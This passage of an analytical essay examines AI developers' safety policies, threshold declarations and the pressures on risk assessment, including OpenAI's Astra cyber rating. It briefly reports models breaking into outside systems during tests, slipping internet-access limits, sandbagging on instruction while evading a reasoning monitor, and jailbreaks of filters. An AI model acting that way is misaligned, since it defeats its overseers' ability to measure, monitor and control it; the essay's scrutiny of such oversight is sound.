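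Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly through this shared knowledge, and less through the threat of a halt. That view is convenient for defending the revised policy, which keeps public goals but drops the halt. However, both the shared knowledge and the threat were present during the ASL-3 work, so Anthropic's experience can't show which mattered more.

Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, found it strange to count this case as a success. He believed about ten hours of work was enough to jailbreak any model, which would hardly slow down anyone serious about building a biological weapon. His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which the filters didn't cover at the time. But the testers who produced it said they later got past the filters on biology too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic fixed the weakness after they reported it. Another commenter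 pointed out that an attacker who has to send many queries is easier to catch. The filters therefore seem to be a real obstacle, though not a large one for a skilled and patient attacker.

Karnofsky claims only a proof of concept. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, since the same people might have achieved moderate protection over a wider range of topics.

### Two readings of the security standard

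The RSP also started a company-wide push for ASL-3 security, which Karnofsky considers a mixed case. Much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because a model's weights are large, these limits make them slow to steal. Copying one terabyte at ten megabits per second, for example, would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice.

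Karnofsky thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to expand its security capacity more aggressively. He calls the data limits a fairly good bet, but he is less sure that protecting the model weights deserved so much attention. Defending them against the strongest attackers is harder than he used to think, and he takes responsibility for having emphasised it in the past. He worries that Anthropic may have neglected the "unsexy" side of security as a result, meaning the many small improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks, including those that have nothing to do with weights.

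Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he thinks the company probably meets this easier version even without the data limits. If he is right on both points, the data limits, which got the most attention, made no difference to whether Anthropic met the standard under either reading, though they may still have been worth having. A standard that its staff read in two ways puts little pressure on a company, because the company can choose the easier reading when time runs short.

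### ASL-4 and the pressure on risk assessment

The clearest failure Karnofsky describes is the preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5. The old policy gave few details about these levels. Staff generally understood that once a model could seriously help expert weapons teams or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic would need to protect its weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps prevent such attackers from jailbreaking its models. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years.

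Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cites a report by the think tank RAND, which says that security against the best-resourced states is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared when the company turned to these goals. As Karnofsky describes it, Anthropic could either try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

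The people assessing the models knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a critic challenged him about this, he explained that he meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit they were wrong, and not pressure from executives.

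Both kinds of pressure fit the earlier sketch, as does the difference between the levels. Anthropic declared ASL-3 as a precaution when the safeguards were achievable, but its staff felt strong pressure not to declare the next thresholds, which called for safeguards that were not achievable.

The sketch can also show the loss of urgency if we add the chance that preparatory work succeeds. A developer with an even chance of having to declare gained 175 from work that cut the cost of declaring from 400 to 50. If that work has only a 5% chance of succeeding, it is worth about 9, while reading an ambiguous result favourably would still save the developer 150. When a threshold is expensive and nobody can realistically prepare for it, the forcing function nearly disappears, but the temptation to read results favourably remains.

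Karnofsky also writes that the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessment "on a daily basis", though he says the company made no unreasonable calls. These statements can both be true if the evidence allows a wide range of reasonable answers and the pressure affects which one people choose.

The pressure Karnofsky describes may have contributed to Anthropic's one-sided follow-ups to its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, though nobody has shown that it did. Honest people under that kind of pressure could easily end up double-checking only the unwelcome answers.

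### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning likely to remain a good use of effort as circumstances change. The original targets were instead set by starting with a threat and working out what protection would make the risk low. He compares the two approaches to running a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster if he were trying for a personal record than for a world record.

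He had accepted the older method because he expected companies to push back against anything they couldn't do, and because he thought some goals might turn out to be easier than they looked or AI might advance slowly enough to leave time for them. He already doubted that anyone could keep state-backed thieves out if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he assumed companies would "figure something out". He also did not expect people to treat the policy as a hard promise that would be very difficult to revise.

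Karnofsky's idea of what is achievable assumes that Anthropic doesn't slow down much. Under the original design, an unreachable target was a reason to pause and not necessarily a fault in the policy. Someone who thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would be worthwhile could accept everything he says about morale and still think the ASL-4 requirement was about right.

Asking what is achievable also gives the company another judgement it can make in its own favour. The people who would do the work know best how hard it is, but they can make their own lives easier by being pessimistic. A target the company can reach may still leave the risk high. Karnofsky accepts this last point, since he never believed that voluntary policies alone could make the risk very low.

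### Whether a company can measure what would stop it

A commenter called aysja drew a harsher conclusion from the same testimony. She argued that if the damage from a pause created pressure to misrepresent the risk, this should cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, yet the company had responded by committing to even less. She added that the conflict between commercial success and safety would grow as models became more powerful, and that Anthropic would now be free to deploy very unsafe ones.

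The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes up her point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, he writes, then its experiment in self-government has failed, though gracefully, because the company noticed. He also doubts that the new policy avoids the problem. It relies on "strong" arguments that the risk is low, and presumably Anthropic decides which arguments are strong. He thinks a company can always produce an argument it finds convincing if it wants one badly enough.

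Karnofsky replied that feeling unhealthy pressure doesn't mean governance has failed, because people feel such pressure all the time. He also rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless than a flexible one.

The first reply is right about individuals but doesn't fully answer the objection. Scientists often don't tell the person judging a sample which group it came from, because even honest people can see what they hope to see. So the pressure at Anthropic is nothing shameful, but a company that knows about it should have procedures to protect its findings, and the outcome depends on how good those procedures are.

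Karnofsky's remedy is to stop a bad conclusion from automatically leading to a halt, which he expects will make it easier to write honestly about risk. Zvi agrees that this should make the company's new Risk Reports more honest and complete. But an alarming report could still worry customers, investors and regulators, so the pressure probably weakens but doesn't go away.

Another remedy would be to keep the commitment and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Zvi asks why anyone would ever not want external review. Karnofsky replies that it is high-stakes and experimental. A reviewer sees very sensitive information and has a lot of credibility, so a company would find it hard to defend itself in public against an unreasonable verdict. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become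 major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky wants regular reviews as soon as possible, but Anthropic has promised them only at a very high level of capability, which he admits should ideally be somewhat lower.

These are good reasons to introduce outside judges carefully, but they don't show that the company would judge better. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more accurately once someone other than the companies they audited chose, paid and checked them.

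Using outside judges would not resolve most of Karnofsky's complaint about ASL-4. If they found that a model was over the threshold, the old policy would still have required safeguards that he thinks Anthropic couldn't build in time, and he would object to the resulting pause even if the finding was accurate. The pressure on staff is therefore a strong argument for having outsiders do the measurement, but a weaker one for dropping the commitment.

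### How far to believe the account

Karnofsky has an obvious financial interest in this conclusion. A pause at ASL-4 might have cost Anthropic a lot of business, and his household would have shared the loss. One commenter was astonished that people had written him such long replies without mentioning this interest.

Karnofsky's best defence against the charge of bias is that he has held similar views for a long time. He proposed an escape clause in 2024, before he joined Anthropic full-time. Habryka complains that other Anthropic employees misled him about how binding the policy was, but found Karnofsky's comments clear and consistent. However, Karnofsky's marriage is older than any of these policies, so his consistency doesn't rule out bias.

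Karnofsky had apparently decided in favour of the revision before much of the experience he now cites in support of it. He started pushing for it in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time and three months before the company declared ASL-3, though he may have seen early signs of trouble as an adviser.

At least one colleague confirms part of the account. In an earlier post by Zvi, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee Drake Thomas says that the original approach leads to poor priorities and has "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics" (how people form beliefs). Thomas doesn't sound eager to drop the first policy, since he felt something like grief for its spirit when he read drafts of the new one. But he also considers the new policy a substantial improvement, and he describes no specific case. He recalls that staff could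 already read early discussions of a similar policy in January 2025, which suggests that Karnofsky was not the only one dissatisfied.

Other colleagues emphasised different reasons for the change. Zvi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment would be for policy and coordination. These explanations concern conditions outside the company, so they neither confirm nor contradict Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside it. Karnofsky acknowledges that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed, and he believes both his own and the leadership's are honest.

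Habryka's account is harder to interpret, and it is a critic's report of private conversations. He says Anthropic employees told him the company was on track to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. When he called that level of security unachievable, many of them dismissed him as lacking expertise. They may have sincerely believed the company was on track, in which case Karnofsky's view that the goal was out of reach was far from universal. Or Habryka may have been seeing, from outside, the effect of pressure to declare the safeguards on track.

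Another commenter, apparently an Anthropic employee, gives a reason to think the pressure has limits. He believes at least a dozen people would resign and speak out if the company hid important evidence of risk to avoid regulation. He knows of no case in which it withheld bad news about alignment for such a reason, although it might withhold details that were commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish. This offers some reassurance about deliberate concealment but less about borderline judgements, because few people would resign over a colleague's slightly too generous reading of a doubtful result.

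Part of Karnofsky's testimony goes against his own interest, which usually makes testimony more believable. He says that the assessors were under pressure to reach one answer, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt earlier findings that Anthropic's models were below these thresholds. But the same admission supports dropping a burdensome commitment, so describing the pressure as strong helps his case for the revision. He also says that the pressure led to no unreasonable decisions, which suits him as someone who works at Anthropic. He may well be right on both points, but they are also the most convenient combination for a person in his position.

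His claim that the pressure existed is quite believable, since Thomas supports it and it fits the experience of other industries. The strength of that pressure is much less certain, because the evidence is mainly his own impression. His statement that the company's decisions were reasonable is the weakest evidence in his account, because he helped the company apply the policy.

The account may not apply to other developers either. Karnofsky expects this distortion at companies where many people sincerely want to reduce risk. He thinks a company that adopted its policy to look good would hardly notice the commitment and would abandon it once it became burdensome. The earlier sketch had a similar result for a developer willing to ignore its policy. Staff at a less committed company might therefore report less pressure without being any more honest about their models.

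Karnofsky doesn't connect the pressure to a particular model or meeting. An outsider would have to examine Anthropic's decisions one by one to find out whether they were reasonable.

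## What the record of threshold decisions shows

If the theory is right, developers should readily declare that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences for them are minor, and hesitate when they are serious. By late 2026, developers had made enough decisions for a rough check. In 2025 and early 2026, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold mostly meant switching on protections the developer had already built. The higher thresholds called for protections that nobody had yet, or for a halt.

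### Declarations that came with a launch

Anthropic made its precautionary declaration in May 2025, on the same day it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold concerned a model's ability to help novices make weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out this capability, as it had for every earlier model, because its models' knowledge of the subject had kept improving. As a result, the company had to do the engineering work that Karnofsky describes, and its filters blocked some harmless questions, but there was no delay that outsiders could see.

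Eight days before the launch, Anthropic made its security standard a little easier to meet. According to its list of policy changes, the company amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. Until then, the text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may only have settled the disagreement among staff that Karnofsky recalls, but it did so in favour of the easier reading.

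OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It again introduced the safeguards and the product together. OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

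More than a year later, the biology rating was still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model exceeded the alarm level on three of four tests for High, though two of the three may be saturated, and that laboratory studies might overturn the rating. OpenAI also counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's knowledge. Astra refused more often than earlier models, which inflated its scores, and OpenAI let the result stand. This was a strict reading of doubtful evidence, but it added little burden by then because the safeguards for High in biology had been running since 2025.

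Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent came in August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company sets alert levels below its thresholds as an early warning. In the model card, it reported that Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction. It had not determined that the model had reached the threshold itself, but it took much the same steps as its rivals, releasing the model with extra protections while it continued testing.

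The next declaration concerned hacking. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High and released it.

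This time the declaration led to a public dispute. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had skipped some safeguards its own framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against a model that misbehaves on its own, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model was High in cyber "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. It also conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

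The framework's wording gives some support to each side. It contains the phrase "in conjunction with", but only in the column that describes the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, includes protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy, although only for large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

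Whoever is right in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI applied the label without hesitation and then interpreted its requirements narrowly. This looks like a real case of the pressure described in the earlier sketch, which continued after the developer declared that it had crossed a threshold because somebody still had to decide which safeguards were enough.

All of these decisions fit the theory, but they barely test it, because declaring imposed so little burden that a cautious company and a selfish one would both have done it. The burden was small partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had started the work early, which the forcing function helped bring about.

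### The lines Anthropic says its models have not crossed

Crossing the higher thresholds would have placed a greater burden on Anthropic, and the company has found that its models have not crossed them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

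Both statements can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work on a known weapon without enabling the team to build a new one. But the distinction is subtle, and Anthropic has drawn it in different places. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Someone who compared that description with the 2026 statement about Mythos 5 might have expected a positive finding, or at least a precautionary one.

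Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the system card, "to better track the threat model of concern". A company testing a powerful model is well placed to notice a badly drawn threshold, but it also has a lot to gain from moving it. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether the test results influenced the wording.

The other threshold with demanding requirements concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Nine months earlier, it had responded to a similar difficulty over weapons by declaring a higher safety level as a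 precaution, but it did not do so for AI research.

Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, having promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If the model had been over the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify in writing the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. So the company did something close to what the threshold required without saying that the model had reached it. That is reassuring for anyone who cares mainly about the protections, but less so for anyone who was counting on a declaration to warn governments and other developers.

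Later in 2026, Anthropic reported in its system cards that it had found no sustained doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is roughly how the policy now defines the threshold. A company could therefore double each researcher's output without crossing it. In September, Anthropic also reported that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work.

A simple calculation shows that these two findings are compatible. Suppose research is a series of steps, Claude leads 26% of them, and it finishes those steps instantly. The research then takes 74% as long as before, so it is about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to take over half the work. But the 26% figure is poor evidence against a doubling, because Claude also speeds up steps that people lead. METR's estimate of about twice the earlier rate is right at the threshold.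 The doubling must also be sustained, which gives the company another reason to wait before it decides.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible in each case, and its models may be below both thresholds. But a company that wanted to avoid these findings could have made the same arguments.

### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the hardest test so far, because OpenAI had attached a halt to the level that the model reached. Under the April 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

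- find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development if a model reached the Critical threshold, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls for that level. The company said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or lower after mitigation. A critic of the 2025 text noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

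OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and said so publicly the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. It also began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent, where it takes actions as well as answering questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

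The published requirements do not seem to have changed in the meantime. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. When OpenAI declared the level two weeks later, it used the two conditions from the 2025 text almost word for word. So it did not soften the threshold to avoid the finding, but it reached the level without first publishing the update it had said it expected to make.

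It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, or at the latest on 1 September, until OpenAI had a written standard for Critical models. OpenAI describes a partial stop, in which some training and evaluation that already met the new requirements continued, while a significant number of other workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that it had decided what safeguards such a model needed by the time it said Astra had reached that level.

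That defence depends on the date of the declaration, which OpenAI chose. For 25 days it had a model that it could not show was below the threshold. In biology, OpenAI had treated a model as High because of the same doubt. With Astra, it tightened security at once but did not impose the full halt. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. A partial pause fits that instruction better than it fits the word "halt". OpenAI has described many of its new controls, but outsiders can't check whether they amount to a standard for Critical models, because it had not published one when it released Astra.

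### A declaration the evidence did not force

Astra's strongest results came from long attempts on real software. According to OpenAI, its experts gave the model source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an operating system with strong protections.

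Other results were less conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memorisation helped. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

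OpenAI could have quoted Irregular and argued for keeping Astra at High, because the first condition for Critical mentions "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's own experts reported on only two, a browser and an operating system. It declared Astra Critical anyway. This counts against the strong version of the theory, which holds that developers always choose the convenient reading of doubtful evidence when crossing a threshold would be burdensome.

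The finding was expensive for OpenAI, though perhaps less so than the word "halt" suggests. The release came 27 days after the first announcement. In the sketch, where delay cost 50 a month, a delay of that length would cost about 45, and a purely selfish developer would declare at a probability of 0.09. OpenAI also estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". At first, it limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

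In early August, however, OpenAI may not have known that four weeks would be enough. If it expected a much longer delay, announcing that it could not rule out Critical took more courage than it now appears from the dates. But the announcement did not commit OpenAI to a delay of any particular length, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

There is some evidence that Astra's safeguards were a real improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, and that filters and account checks provide further protection. In tests modelled on a real break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes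 get past the company's monitors when testers tell it to. All of these measurements are OpenAI's own, so they show that the company did substantial work in August, but not that an independent judge would have accepted the result by September.

Two features of this case made honesty easier than it would be for most thresholds. First, hacking ability is fairly easy to demonstrate, since an attack on a browser either works or doesn't, so OpenAI spent little time in the grey zone. Second, the announcement came soon after agents running on other OpenAI models had, during a test, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. With that incident in the news, not declaring Astra would have been unusually risky, which means that L in the sketch had gone up.

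### Pauses after a threshold and pauses after an accident

Several pauses in 2026 were unrelated to capability thresholds, though press accounts often conflated them. Some pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

| What stopped in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
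| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements, from 7 August | The Critical threshold |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests, for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during evaluations |
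| OpenAI: other training and tool use for its most capable models, in late September | Agents that got round limits on their internet access or probed outside sites |
| OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The second row includes the word "mainly" because OpenAI's accounts differ slightly. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. In the September declaration, it linked the two-week pause to the break-in alone. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press linked the late September pause to different incidents, but neither linked it to a threshold. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported citing *The Wall Street Journal*, followed from how the model behaved in tests, not from a finding that it had crossed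 a new capability threshold.

In February 2026, Karnofsky forecast that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like these. Six months later, OpenAI committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks and cited its framework as the reason. Axios thought it might be the first frontier developer to make such a commitment. The forecast now looks less likely to be right than it did. It still holds if "significantly" means more than a partial pause and a delay of about a month, after which OpenAI launched what it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It's also impossible to know whether OpenAI would have done as much because of the threshold alone, without the embarrassment of the break-in.

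The accidents weakened the reasoning behind the forecast more than the forecast itself. If competition made it almost impossible for a company to pause alone, that should have been true after an accident too. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work, in some cases for weeks, without waiting for their rivals to agree. The pauses were short, and some of the work would have been foolish to continue while the company's own systems were insecure. But the pauses still suggest that companies can stop when the danger is obvious to them and to everyone else. A threshold is supposed to make them stop before the danger is that obvious, and the Astra pause is the only one in the table that clearly came that early.

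### Findings that nobody published

The decisions suggest that developers ask for more proof when crossing a threshold has heavier consequences for them. They acted on the thresholds for helping novices with weapons and for High capability in hacking because they could not rule those capabilities out. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out automated AI research, but did not declare that threshold crossed. OpenAI did act on a suspicion about Astra, but it stopped less than its framework seemed to require, and by the time it declared the model Critical it was satisfied with its safeguards. This pattern is roughly what the theory predicts, but it could also have arisen innocently, because higher thresholds are further away and models should cross them less often. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

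One negative finding is hard to explain as a way to avoid adding safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement, the level at which the model would be like giving every researcher at the company a capable research engineer. The only safeguard listed for that level is High-standard security, which the biology and hacking ratings already required. OpenAI would have had almost nothing extra to build, though a positive finding would have put the model one step from another threshold that requires a halt.

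Other negative findings depend heavily on tests that the developer chose. OpenAI had used three tests of biological design to check whether Astra was Critical in biology. It retired two and added three, and Astra stayed below the cutoff on all four tests in the new set. The company says it began replacing the tests before it started evaluating Astra, and its reasons are sensible. In one retired test, some early versions of the model had picked up a hint about the right answer from the name of a computer setting. But OpenAI also sets the cutoffs. It found this difficult for a new test about how viruses evolve, and settled on a figure by drawing on internal discussion, a statistical baseline and a survey of 14 outside experts.

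A model could also cause a false negative by doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the result isn't evidence that it hid anything in the real evaluations, but it does mean that an honest developer may not realise it should have made some declarations.

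Outsiders usually learn that a developer's tests were too weak only if the developer tells them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving out repeated attempts can lower a score a great deal, as the earlier example showed, but Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had missed anything substantial. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these problems, but outsiders could not have discovered them from the published findings.

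Some models never get a public finding. The 2025 framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if the company uses them only internally. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered in doubtful cases. OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI should have declared the model Critical, since that threshold is higher than a single successful attack. But the public learned about the model's abilities from an accident, before any declaration.

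Suppose one developer tests ten models thoroughly, finds that three exceed a threshold, and declares all three. A second developer also has ten models, six of which exceed the threshold, but it tests them less thoroughly and finds and declares only three. Their published records would be identical, and the second developer might sincerely believe it had missed nothing.

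## What the rewritten policies show, and what laws add

Outsiders can compare a developer's policy with earlier versions, though they can't see how many weeks the developer spent on elicitation. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, with notes on what it changed and why. It published four versions in the first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026.

A developer that dislikes its own rule can move the threshold, or it can reduce what the rule requires when a model crosses it. Take the developer in the earlier sketch that thinks there is a 50% chance its model is over the threshold. Its promise obliges it to declare, which would mean a loss of 400. Suppose that rewriting the policy would mean a loss of 100 in trust. If the developer moves the threshold out of reach, it no longer has to declare, and outsiders hear nothing about the model. It loses that 100 plus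 the expected 250 from staying silent, for a total of 350. If it instead trims the required safeguards so that declaring means a loss of only 50, it loses 150 in total, plus its share of any harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented. Outsiders then get an honest declaration with less protection behind it. Either rewrite can leave the developer with a smaller loss than keeping the promise.

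### Fixed tests give way to judgement

Anthropic made its first big revision to its policy in October 2024. It dropped the tests it had specified in advance, the fixed allowance for elicitation and the sixfold safety buffer, and instead asked its staff for a written argument that a model was still comfortably below the threshold. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests were changing too fast for the board to approve each one beforehand.

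Requiring a convincing case was stricter in one respect, because a company can't make one by relying on a pass mark it knows to be useless. But the company also picks the evidence, and its own executives decide whether the case is convincing.

Other parts of the revision were looser. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have automatically strengthened its safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The revision made that ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its existing models against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers, because it didn't consider those models dangerous yet. However, it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The first ASL-3 declaration was seven months away, so no strong safeguards were about to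 fall due, and there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic was trying to avoid a particular finding.

Anthropic admitted four lapses in that first year, and it responded to three of them by changing or clarifying the rule. After the late tests, it lengthened the interval between tests. It had also replaced some of the specified tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. It resolved the ambiguity. In one field it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it dropped the buffer. For the fourth lapse, the weak elicitation, it promised to keep better track of gaps in elicitation.

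Each decision was reasonable on its own. The three-day delay harmed nobody, and Anthropic said that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about a buffer. But a forcing function works only if people expect the rule to stay the same when they miss it. Staff who have watched the company adjust three of four rules after missing them may reasonably expect it to adjust the next one too.

### The weeks before Claude Opus 4

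On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. With ASL-3 models about to arrive, it would have needed tests for ASL-4. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards 52 days later. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

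The company did some of that work in the same revision, adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and splitting the AI research threshold in two, so it was not simply avoiding the subject. It still had to confirm that a model moving to ASL-3 did not need ASL-4. But it did not settle what protections the new thresholds would require. For state weapons programmes, it said only that it expected to require ASL-4 and would give details in a future update.

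The edit of 14 May, which excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the security standard eight days before the launch, is harder to defend. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines it by access, not skill. The term includes anyone who has access to the systems that process the model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have no such access, but it doesn't cover an engineer with a grudge and legitimate access, even if no government is involved.

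Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get access to a model without safeguards through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights hardly changed the overall risk. Second, it thought that the dangers from a model able to do AI research came mostly from sabotage by the model itself, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights.

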